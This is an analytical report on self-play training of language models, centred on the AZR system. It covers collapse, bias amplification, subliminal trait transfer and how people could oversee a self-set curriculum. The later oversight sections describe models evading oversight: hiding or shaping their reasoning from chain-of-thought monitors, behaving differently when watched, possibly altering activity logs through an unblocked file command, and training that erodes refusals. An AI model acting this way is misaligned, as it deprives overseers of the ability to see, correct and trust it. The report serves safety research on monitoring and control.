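The AZR models showed a mild version of this pattern. They beat their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but the base models did better with many attempts, up to 512 on the coding tests and 2,048 on the maths contests. The base models' lead was not statistically significant, and Chae and colleagues consider it less pronounced than in ordinary RLVR. They suggest that the changing supply of puzzles may help preserve variety.

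They also argue that self-play cannot take a model beyond the solutions its base model could already produce. Taken literally, that limit excludes very little, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. In practice, though, training can only reward answers the model produces, so it has difficulty reinforcing solutions that would turn up once in a billion attempts. The model would then stop improving, but it wouldn't have to get worse.

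The entropy results and the rising diversity that Zhao and colleagues reported can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Entropy measures uncertainty given a particular prompt, and AZR gives the proposer six different examples each time. A proposer that responds fairly predictably to each prompt can still write varied programs if the prompts vary. This would also help explain why performance fell without the examples.

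Freezing the proposer kept entropy higher in the 3-billion-parameter model. Chae and colleagues think this is because ordinary AZR training updates the model for both roles, which speeds up the narrowing. Giving the proposer its highest reward for puzzles solved half the time had little effect on entropy and lowered accuracy by 2%. AZR's own settings include a small bonus for high entropy, with a weight of 0.001. If Chae and colleagues kept that setting, the bonus was too weak to prevent the decline.

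Researchers found no collapse in the difficulty of the puzzles. They took 800 deduction puzzles from different stages of training and had the models attempt each one eight times. Puzzles from later in training were harder, and the models gave longer answers to them.

Chae and colleagues also found that AZR training left about 46% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model unchanged, compared with 94% and 98% in two models trained with ordinary RLVR. Changing more parameters may put more of a model's earlier abilities at risk of being forgotten, but the count doesn't measure how large the changes were, and the models did not all have the same amount of training. The researchers leave open whether self-play reduces or increases forgetting.

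Ordinary test scores can miss this kind of narrowing. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* describes models whose range of predictions shrinks while their accuracy holds steady or improves. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2024, in which first-attempt scores rose while answers became less varied and performance on unfamiliar problems declined. Anyone running AZR for longer would need to track pass@k at large k as well as the usual averages.

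### Systems that mark their own answers

The clearest collapse occurred in R-Zero, a 2025 system that resembles AZR but has no executor. One copy of a model, the questioner, writes maths questions. Another copy, the solver, answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The questioner's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one.

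In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by round three, then fell to 34.60 by round ten. This counts as collapse because the model finished well below where it started.

Bad questions were one cause. Li and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge 200 questions from each round. The share it found valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. The rest had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or similar faults.

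R-Zero's filter made this worse. To select for moderate difficulty, it keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the answers agree. But answers can also disagree because a question is ambiguous, and after filtering, only 27.64% of the questions in round five were valid.

To test whether the bad questions did any harm, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions included the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second. The model averaged 49.91 after training on the repaired version, compared with 46.54 after training on the original.

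R-Zero's questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17.0% of a sample in round one and 69.0% in round five. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it measures repetition by comparing wording, so it split the largest type into 22 groups. AZR's comparison of syntax trees could have the same weakness, since two programs can look different but require the same reasoning.

Li and colleagues then built R-Quest, which trains the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to detect repeated question types.

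| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Maths average after ten rounds | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Valid questions in round one | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round ten | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Correct majority answers to valid questions, round ten | 2.06% | 54.69% |
| Share of five commonest types, round five | 69.0% | 24.0% |

R-Quest's stability depends partly on examples labelled by another model, GPT-5.6-Sol. These examples taught the solver to spot invalid questions, and every training round includes some of them. This is closer to keeping a little original data in the bell-curve example than to learning with no outside data.

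Of the two repairs, the feedback on validity mattered more. R-Quest collapsed in the later rounds without it, but declined more gently and stayed above the base model without the feedback on novelty. AZR resembles the second case, because the executor ensures that nearly every puzzle has a definite answer but nothing checks whether the type of puzzle is new. By analogy, a long AZR run would be more likely to stagnate or slowly decline than to crash. This comparison is only a rough guide, because it involves one small model and a different subject.

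AZR's main runs produced 96,000 proposals (192 per step for 500 steps), close to the roughly 100,000 candidate questions that R-Zero produced for its solver over ten rounds. R-Zero had begun to decline after about 30,000. The systems use their questions differently, but AZR seems to have lasted longer.

Other self-training systems have plateaued or kept improving. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to search for information, and its solvers peaked within about 50 steps, with further rounds adding little or nothing. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model that locates things in satellite images improved from 63.19% to 71.29% over six rounds and was levelling off by the end. Adding more queries from an existing collection improved it further, so its plateau came mainly from a limited supply of material. AZR writes its own puzzles, so it cannot run out of material in quite the same way, but it could run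 out of new kinds of puzzles.

*MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images as well as text, reports steady gains over five rounds, from 50.7% to 56.6%. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which also uses some human-labelled data, a model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds, so a model that marks its own answers does not always decline. Both tests were short, though. R-Zero performed best after three rounds, and a study that stopped there would have missed its later decline.

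Checking code does not automatically rule out collapse either. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites a 2026 study of reinforcement learning on code in which performance rose and then collapsed. Stopping early recovered part of the lost accuracy. This is a reason to keep earlier copies of the AZR model and test them on problems the proposer did not write.

### Must self-training degenerate?

In January 2026, *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) made the broadest argument for collapse, claiming that a model trained on increasingly self-generated data undergoes "inevitably degenerative dynamics". A later version, *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026), limits the claim to systems whose outside signal fades away.

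The argument generalises the bell-curve example. Let α be the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. Each new model imitates a mixture of α parts real data and 1 − α parts its own output. With no outside signal and limited samples, variety falls in expectation. The average of the model's output, μ, changes from one round to the next according to

μ(next) = (1 − α) μ + α μ(real) + noise.

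The second term keeps pulling the model back towards reality as long as α stays above some fixed level, but if α shrinks towards zero, the pull disappears and errors accumulate as a random walk.

AZR does not fit these assumptions well. Zenil counts environment feedback and an external checker's results as outside signal, and the Python executor scores every answer the AZR solver gives. AZR also does not imitate its own average output, so a frequent answer that the executor scores as wrong should become rarer.

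Zenil also says that the argument about imperfect checkers does not apply where a "formal, executable environment" determines what is true, and this exception covers AZR's answers almost exactly. Where the checker is another learned model or a crude measure, Zenil expects the model to exploit it. This part of the paper is a short remark without a proof, but R-Zero's decline is consistent with it.

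The theorems are less informative about the proposer. They assume a true distribution for the model to match, such as all human text, and there is no true distribution of Python puzzles. The executor can't correct the proposer's mixture of puzzles, because nobody has defined what a healthy mixture is. Zenil's results therefore don't show whether the puzzles will become repetitive.

A shrinking share of outside data also doesn't always cause collapse. In the bell-curve case that keeps every sample, the original data make up 1% of the pile after 100 rounds, and their share keeps falling towards zero. The expected variance still never drops below 98%, because each new batch has less influence than the last. Zenil's random-walk argument, by contrast, assumes that the noise stays the same size in every round.

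Zenil also argues that a closed loop cannot gain information about the real world, much as Wei and colleagues said of "zero" self-play. The argument is sound for facts, but the model could still become more skilled.

Other theoretical work is more favourable to systems like AZR. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) finds that code executors, games and proof checkers make self-improvement more stable by giving less noisy feedback. It also derives a limit on long-run progress, because a model that optimises a stand-in for the real goal gradually drifts from it. AZR uses the solver's failure rate as a stand-in for how much a puzzle teaches.

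### Self-play from a random start

AZR starts from a model that was trained on a great deal of human text, so its early progress might come from drawing out abilities the model already had. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed that possibility by starting with random parameters.

The researchers' generator writes programs in a tiny language that can, in principle, express any computation. Each program outputs a string of bytes, which a second model, the learner, practises predicting. Neither model trains on human data. The researchers then tested how well the learner predicted real text, images, music, speech and DNA that it had never seen.

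Its predictions improved steadily with more computing power. The researchers fitted the results with

L = E + A C^(−a),

where L is the prediction error, C is the amount of computing, and E is a floor that the error approaches but doesn't cross. This is a pattern of diminishing returns, with no sign of collapse in runs of up to 34 billion tokens. The learner also improved much faster than one that practised on programs from a fixed random source, so the changing curriculum itself was useful.

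The results are about predicting the next byte, which is very different from solving maths problems or writing software. The researchers also used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train the models. Still, the experiment is a strong counterexample to the idea that a model must get worse if it learns only from tasks that it and a partner invent.

The design differs from AZR's in ways that probably matter. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for programs whose output was hard to predict, but saw that the generator could earn this reward by adding random bytes. They instead reward a program if learning from its output would move the learner's parameters along the same line as the learner's recent progress. Noise should score poorly because it pushes the parameters in no consistent direction. Material the learner has already mastered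 should also score poorly.

They also replay old programs, as AZR does, and add two protections that AZR lacks. A KL penalty keeps the generator close to a distribution in which all programs of the same length are equally likely. The system also makes small random changes to successful programs and trains on the results, which introduces programs that the generator did not write. AZR could similarly alter old puzzles at random and use its executor to discard the ones that no longer run.

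## Can self-generated training pass on or amplify bias?

AZR training could preserve or strengthen biases in the base model, but nobody appears to have published a test of AZR models for social bias. Zhao and colleagues evaluated their models only on code and maths. The press warnings did not specify the kind of bias, which could be social prejudice from pretraining, mistakes that a model reinforces by learning from them, or a lopsided choice of training puzzles. The code executor guards well against most mistakes, but it can't detect the other two kinds.

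### Prejudice in a valid puzzle

A base model learns from text that more often presents nurses as women and engineers as men. It could carry that association into a puzzle like this made-up one:

```python
def job(person):
    if person["gender"] == "female":
        return "nurse"
    return "engineer"
```

The function would pass all the executor's tests. The executor checks that an answer agrees with the program, whatever assumptions about people are written into it, so a solver that ignored the code and guessed from the stereotype would earn the full reward. If the proposer had swapped the two jobs, the same guess would lose reward.

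AZR probably sets few puzzles that involve prejudice. The examples that Zhao and colleagues describe include string manipulation, dynamic programming and the area of a triangle. But training on harmless puzzles made the Qwen models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and it could increase or reduce their social biases in a similarly indirect way.

### Bias over repeated rounds

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual argument that self-training amplifies prejudice. Models overproduce the most common patterns in their training data, so their output is more stereotyped than the original text, and each round of training on that output compounds the effect.

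Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small relative of AZR's models. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, the model wrote new biographies and trained on them. After each round, the researchers tested how accurately it identified the professions in real biographies of men and women. The gender gap below is the squared difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged across professions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

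| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, continuing real openings | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| MMLU (%) | 42.14 | 41.97 | 39.54 | 35.54 | 33.82 | 32.08 |
| Gender gap, writing from three examples | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| MMLU (%) | 42.14 | 40.55 | 38.80 | 29.23 | 26.85 | 24.63 |

When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the gap grew by almost half, even though people had written nearly half of the text. When it wrote whole biographies after reading three real ones, the gap rose and then fell back. By then, its MMLU score was no better than guessing, so the gap may have shrunk only because the model had become worse for everyone.

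Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general ability does. The first-round results support this, but both had declined by the end. The gap also grew, to 17.92 and 18.90, when they trained a fresh copy of the starting model in each round, so the biased text did harm even without cumulative training.

Political bias can grow in a similar way. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to continue news articles. When the model trained on its own continuations for three rounds, the share of its output that a classifier judged right-leaning rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. When it trained on real articles instead, the share reached 59.8%. In both cases the researchers reduced the proportion of left-leaning articles each round, to imitate users abandoning a model that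 serves them badly, so that reduction alone can't explain the larger shift.

In a maths version of the experiment, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems shrank instead of growing, but overall accuracy also fell.

Both studies trained models to imitate their own text, so each model learned most from what it already wrote most often. AZR reinforces only responses that earn above-average reward, and its puzzles rarely concern people or politics. Wang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because of the computing power it requires. These results are good evidence that prejudice can grow when nothing selects against it, but weak evidence of how much it would grow in AZR.

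### Mistakes that reinforce themselves

A model that judges its own work can also entrench its errors. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found that six models favoured their own output in translation, text generation and maths. The bias grew as the models revised their answers using their own feedback, while accurate outside feedback reduced it. The models were prompted, not trained, in these experiments, but the executor provides the same sort of outside feedback. In self-play experiments by Chauhan and colleagues, an executor's answers made false beliefs about Python less common, which suggests that this kind of feedback works.

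A gap remains in induction tasks, where the proposer describes a program in words. Suppose a program counts the numbers below a limit, but the proposer's message says it counts numbers "at most" the limit. A solver that also takes "at most" to mean "below" writes the intended program and earns the full reward, while one that takes the message literally fails any test that includes a number equal to the limit. The example outputs may help the solver find the right program, but nothing corrects the message. Training could therefore strengthen a misreading that the two roles share.

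### Traits hidden in numbers

Reading the training data may not be enough to find a bias. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything else and train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with code as well as numbers.

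Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. In a simplified version, a small change d to the parameters gives the teacher its trait. The change also alters its outputs on number prompts, by about Jd, where J describes how outputs respond to parameters. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

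η JᵀJ d.

The overlap between this step and d is η|Jd|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore either moves the student partly in the direction that produced the preference for cats or doesn't move it along that direction at all. If the student had started from different parameters, the same direction might have nothing to do with cats.

Shared parameters now look very helpful for this transfer but not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small Pythia models. Among students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control model, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. The rise was 6.0 points when they shared starting weights but had seen their pretraining data in different orders,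 and 0.8 when both the starting weights and the order differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small model with all its parameters trained, so LoRA can't fully explain the effect.

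Other results suggest that screening the data is an unreliable defence. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) lists cases where transfer survived rewriting of the text, or crossed model families through filtered records of agents' actions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained 56 student models on numbers alone, and in 53 of them the internal representations of unrelated images moved closer to the teacher's trait. For the two traits tested, this happened even when the teacher's attitude to the subject was negative. Training may sometimes pass on an association without the accompanying attitude.

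### Can a model pass a trait to itself?

In AZR, the model learns from its own current responses, so the teacher and student are the same. If it trained on a random sample of those responses and weighted them equally, the average update to its parameters would be zero, because the responses already contain its traits in the proportions that its parameters produce. Any change would come from random variation in the sample.

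Rewards can change this. To a first approximation, the average change in a trait after one small update is proportional to

Cov(A, k),

where A is a response's advantage and k is how much the trait strengthens when that response becomes more probable. A trait grows systematically only if the responses that strengthen it tend to earn more reward. Those responses need not mention the trait, as the number experiments show.

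*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge model's preference can pass to the student model it scores. The students wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge scored each list. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal. The researchers compared each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal. In 18 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and animals, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal.

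The shifts typically changed the relative odds of the two animals by only a few per cent, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. But when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, in two of the combinations, the transfer disappeared. The models still changed as much as before, so the trait had evidently been passed on through the reward.

More worrying traits can be passed on this way too. With judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the students' preferences had moved towards the judge's in four of twelve combinations by the end of training, and away from the judge's in two.

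AZR has no judge that could pass on its own preferences, such as for a particular animal or for rude answers. AZR's rewards could consistently strengthen a social prejudice only if it were connected with solving puzzles or setting hard ones. The buffer holds puzzles from earlier versions of the model, which share its starting weights, but AZR shows them to the model as prompts and doesn't train it to reproduce them.

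AZR's rewards could still shift preferences that have no obvious link to code. Kim and Choi found that their students' animal preferences also changed for reasons unrelated to either judge's animal, such as learning the required format. These changes varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the trait signal.

Subliminal learning would be a more direct concern if a developer used an AZR model's answers to train another copy of its base model. Shao and colleagues did something close to this, and the student ended up less safe than the AZR model. A hidden trait might have contributed, but inheriting one wouldn't normally make a student less safe than its teacher, so ordinary loss of refusals during fine-tuning is at least part of the explanation.

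### How a small preference can grow

The same reasoning shows how AZR's choice of puzzles could become lopsided. Suppose the proposer writes equal numbers of string puzzles and number puzzles. The string puzzles earn 0.52 on average and the number puzzles 0.48, and the standard deviation of all the rewards is 0.4. The difference between their average advantages is then

(0.52 − 0.48) / 0.4 = 0.1.

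As a simple model of learning, suppose each update multiplies the probability of each kind by exp(0.1 × its average advantage), then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The odds of a string puzzle grow by about 1% per update and equal exp(0.01t) after t updates.

| Updates | String puzzles among new proposals | String puzzles in the whole buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 73% | 62% |
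| 200 | 88% | 72% |
| 500 | 99% | 86% |

The speed depends on the assumed step size, and AZR's real speed is unknown. The buffer changes more slowly because it keeps old puzzles. But induction tasks reuse its programs, so a lopsided buffer would affect those tasks too. AZR prevents one kind of imbalance by giving deduction, abduction and induction the same number of places in every update.

The learnability reward can also correct an imbalance. By the formula for the proposer's expected reward, a reward of 0.52 for string puzzles means the solver succeeds on about 47% of them, and a reward of 0.48 for number puzzles means it succeeds on about 52%. If practice raised the solver's success on string puzzles by four or five percentage points, the two rewards would be about equal, and further improvement on string puzzles would make number puzzles more rewarding. The preference for string puzzles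 would keep growing only if the proposer kept making them harder, perhaps just by using longer strings.

Chance can shift the mix even when both kinds of puzzle earn the same reward. With 64 proposals per update and the same step size, the share of string puzzles would end up between about 36% and 64% after 500 updates in roughly two-thirds of runs. A small but steady difference in reward would shift the mix much more.

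The executor checks puzzles one at a time, so it would accept every puzzle in these examples. R-Zero's questions did become lopsided, and the diversity measures that Zhao and colleagues tracked can't rule out a similar imbalance in AZR.

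## How could people oversee a system that sets its own curriculum?

Zhao and colleagues wrote that their method "still necessitates oversight", but they did not say who should check what. In May 2025, a forum user called alapmi asked alignment researchers how to think about a learner that expands its own range of tasks. Many methods for training models to behave well assume that developers fix the tasks and then shape the rewards, but in AZR the learner makes the tasks.

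A fixed collection of training problems needs checking only once. A developer who samples 57,000 human-written problems and finds wrong answers to 1% of them can expect that error rate to hold throughout training. But AZR's puzzles change at every training step. The proposer also gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often, up to a point, so faulty puzzles could become more common after someone has checked the early ones.

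Some parts of AZR stay fixed, including the form of the tasks and the executor that checks them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a later system might learn how to turn proposals into checked tasks, which would make the most dependable part of the design less fixed.

alapmi asked whether existing proposals such as debate would still work. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person judges. Two models could equally well argue about whether a puzzle is ambiguous or harmful. But the judge would see one puzzle at a time, and a curriculum can become lopsided even when each puzzle looks fine.

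### Are self-set tasks the problem?

People who replied to the question disagreed about how much self-set tasks matter. One argued that safeguards that treat a model as a black box, such as having another model watch it and planting occasional traps, should work as well as before. This commenter blamed reinforcement learning in general, because the model learns from a reward instead of human data. The safety tests only partly support that view. Training on human-written problems weakened some models, but imitating worked solutions, which involves no reward, weakened them more.

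Another commenter described a danger specific to self-set tasks. The proposer might discover that a puzzle becomes harder if the solver finds it objectionable, perhaps because it seems to involve hacking. The solver would then learn to overcome its reluctance, which might lead to broader misbehaviour.

AZR's rewards could train an assistant to stop refusing. Suppose it refuses an easy but unpleasant puzzle in six of eight attempts and solves it in the other two. The proposer earns 0.75, the same as if the solver had tried and failed six times. The solver scores −0.5 or lower for each refusal and 1 for each correct answer, so training pushes it to comply. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the puzzles they checked, so there is no sign that this has happened. It would be more likely in a finished assistant, which refuses more often.

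The commenter who defended black-box safeguards also saw a possible use for AZR's method in alignment. AZR turns what a model already knows about code into a training signal, and a similar loop might do the same with what a model knows about human preferences. The commenter added that nobody knows where human feedback is essential. Preferences also have no equivalent of the Python interpreter, which AZR uses to check answers.

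### One problem instead of thousands

The reply with the most practical consequences was that the system might not need to write its own puzzles. The supporting evidence came from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 35.9%, and training on two gave 36.6%.

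The problems don't have to be special. One of that pair is an algebra question about wind pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually solve all of it except the final cube root, and the answer key gave 12.8 when the true value is closer to 12.7. Nearly every problem the researchers tried on its own gave a large improvement, though for some, much of the gain may have come from teaching the model to format its answers properly. A bonus for varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the score on one benchmark by 27.4 points.

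These results suggest that much of this training draws out abilities the model already has, and that a few questions are enough to do so. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen maths problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better still.

A single problem chosen by hand is easier to check, because a person can read it in a minute, whereas AZR's proposer writes about 96,000 proposals in a run. But a model trained on one problem still produces 1,024 responses to it at every step. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the model's reasoning on that problem became a jumble of languages with the correct working mixed in, although its reasoning on test problems stayed readable. Choosing the curriculum by hand therefore doesn't guarantee that people can follow what the model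 writes during training.

Results from one-example training haven't shown that self-written puzzles are useless. The commenter granted that generating tasks for a particular purpose could still produce important new abilities. Zhao and colleagues cite the one-example result but don't report training AZR on a single fixed puzzle. Such a run would take little compute and would help show how much AZR's changing curriculum adds.

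### The prompt, the buffer and the reward

The easiest thing to change is the proposer's prompt. Someone could remove the mention of an I.Q. test, ask for puzzles on particular subjects and rule out puzzles about people. If the Llama model's boasting came from its instructions, this might stop it. But AZR rewards a valid proposal only for how often the solver fails. An off-topic puzzle that the solver fails three times in four gets a higher reward than an on-topic one that it fails half the time. Over hundreds of updates, the instructions could lose much of their influence.

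The task buffer gives people the most influence at the start. At each step, AZR writes 64 deduction proposals with six examples each, so it draws 384 examples from the deduction buffer. If the buffer starts with 256 puzzles and gains 64 per step, each puzzle appears on average

384 / (256 + 64t) = 6 / (4 + t)

times at step t. Over 500 steps, a puzzle from the starting set appears in about 30 prompts. One that enters at step 250 appears in about four. The same starting programs also go into the abduction buffer, which doubles their influence. Reading all 256 would take a person about a day, and could catch leaked answers, ambiguous programs and stereotypes before they spread.

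Later puzzles need an automatic filter. It could reject a program that contains its own answer, or count the kinds of puzzle and warn when one kind dominates. It would inevitably discard some good puzzles. The filter has to act before the reward, because if it removes a puzzle after the update, the model has already learned to write more puzzles like it.

AZR's existing penalty could enforce such a filter, because an invalid proposal costs the proposer a full point. Suppose an undesirable kind of puzzle earns 0.65 on average when it gets through, and an ordinary puzzle earns 0.50. If the filter catches a share d of the undesirable ones, they earn

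0.65(1 − d) − d = 0.65 − 1.65d.

This drops below 0.50 once d exceeds 1/11, so a filter that caught only one in ten would remove the incentive. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the filter catches puzzles at random. If the filter always misses a certain version, training will reward the proposer for writing that version.

The penalty should depend on the puzzle, not on the reasoning before it, because penalizing the reasoning might teach the model to hide its plans, as Baker and colleagues found. Developers could also add the KL penalty that AZR leaves out, but this would require running a second copy of the model on each response and might slow learning.

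### Reading 192,000 responses

AZR is set to generate 384 responses per step, or 192,000 in a run of 500 steps. The solver also makes eight attempts at each valid new puzzle to measure its difficulty, which can add as many as 768,000 more. A person who spent one minute on each of the first 192,000 would need 3,200 hours, or 80 working weeks.

If one response in 10,000 is concerning, a run contains about 19. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

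1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

This chance is about 10% for 1,000 responses and reaches 95% at about 30,000. The table compares random reading with a hypothetical automated monitor that flags 90% of concerning responses and 1% of harmless ones.

| Method | Responses a person reads | Hours, at one minute each | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | 17 | 10% chance of finding any |
| Random sample | 30,000 | 500 | 95% chance of finding at least one |
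| Everything | 192,000 | 3,200 | All 19 |
| Monitor, then a person | 1,940 | 32 | About 17 |

The monitor would save a great deal of work, although more than 99% of its flags would be false alarms. Even a monitor that caught only half of the concerning responses would find about ten of them. Sampling could also require less reading. The Llama passage came from the proposer, and if all such passages do, people could sample only proposals and read half as many responses.

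It is harder to know what a monitor has missed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect cheating and tested it on examples that people had found by hand, but AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Anyone building a monitor for AZR would have only one published passage to test it against, so they would have to search the logs for more or write their own. They would also have to decide whether a boast about outsmarting humans should count if the puzzle that follows is harmless.

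### What monitors could and couldn't do in late 2026

Developers now commonly use one AI model to watch another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors that review both a model's actions and the reasoning it writes to plan them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called reading a model's reasoning promising but imperfect, and warned that the method might not last.

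Oversight does seem to be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One is models' need to write out intermediate steps, without which monitoring reveals little about their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six.

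Another is that models have had little control over what they write while reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this as reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily hide things from a monitor. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data, both of which AZR uses, can each increase that control. However, the researchers call their measures imperfect, and they did not test AZR.

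AZR's reward may also make its reasoning harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that reasoning becomes less useful to monitors when the reward does not match what the developers want. AZR's proposer earns reward for the solver's failures, which are only a rough guide to what a puzzle teaches. However, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor, though the effect depends heavily on the mix of training data. AZR's proposer largely determines that mix, so the effect could change during a run.

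AZR's answers grew longer during training, which gives a monitor more to read, but the codecandide example shows that longer reasoning can still be nonsense. A useful test would measure whether a monitor can predict an AZR model's answers from its reasoning at the start and end of training.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage with extra training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that made models' reasoning more informative about what they would do, including in models the researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor. The researchers have not yet shown that it works on failures that arise naturally in stronger systems.

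Monitors are still worth having. Jordan Taylor of AISI, writing in a personal capacity in May 2026, judged that people can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, but expected catching them to get harder as models improve. Taylor described the state of oversight as "Not great, not terrible". Rein (2026) similarly observed in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that in recent incidents, models left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in activity logs.

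Rein advised protecting the systems that keep those records, in case a model tries to alter them. That applies to AZR because it runs thousands of programs written by the model. The printed list of forbidden modules includes `logging` but not Python's ordinary `open` command, which can overwrite files. Storing the logs on a separate machine would solve this at little cost.

### Safety tests during training

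Testing how the model responds to harmful requests avoids some of the difficulties of reading its reasoning. If developers gave it 400 such requests every 50 steps, they would add 4,000 responses to a run, about 2% of the total. These tests would detect a drop in refusals, whatever the cause. Developers could then stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or add safety training.

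A test of this size misses small changes, because chance alone typically moves the score by two or three points when about 64% of responses are safe. Developers should therefore compare each checkpoint with the original model as well as with the previous one. If safety fell by 1.5 points with each test, an alarm set at five points would never go off when comparing neighbouring checkpoints, but it would go off at the fourth test when comparing with the original model.

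The requests must also cover the right kinds of harm. The smaller coder model lost 7 points on HarmBench but almost entirely stopped refusing malware requests, so a general test alone would have badly understated the change. Developers would also need harmless questions to look for emergent misalignment.

Passing a test may be weaker evidence of safety when a model is more capable. 凤凰网 reported that AISI found models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. This is less of a worry for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024.

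### Keeping the proposer out of training

People could also keep more control of the curriculum by not training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score was just 1.4 points lower (45.4 instead of 46.8), with maths down 2.4 points and coding down 0.4. Each setup was run only once, so chance could account for part of the difference.

Leaving the proposer untrained lowers performance by 1.4 points, but that seems worthwhile because the proposer is then not rewarded for hiding hints, favouring one kind of puzzle or writing whatever confuses the solver. Wei and colleagues also lost little performance when they rewarded their proposer only for valid tasks.

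The experiment still did not give people full control of the curriculum. The proposer was the current model under a different prompt, so training the solver could also change the puzzles. Using a frozen copy of the base model as the proposer would prevent that, but developers would have to keep both models running.

I expect a frozen proposer to hold the solver back more as training goes on. As the solver improves, it will get more of the old proposer's puzzles right and learn less from them. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 50% to less than 0.05 at p = 95%. A stronger solver might also need puzzles that the base model could never write.

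Results from other systems are mixed. The learner that Cowsik and colleagues trained did much better with a changing curriculum than with a fixed random source. But Bailey and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model as a judge, which helped keep a long self-play run on track. Zhao and colleagues say only that training the proposer may not be the most critical factor "for now". They suspect that the two roles interfere with each other during training, and they hope to make the proposer more effective. If they succeed, leaving it untrained will reduce performance more than it does now.

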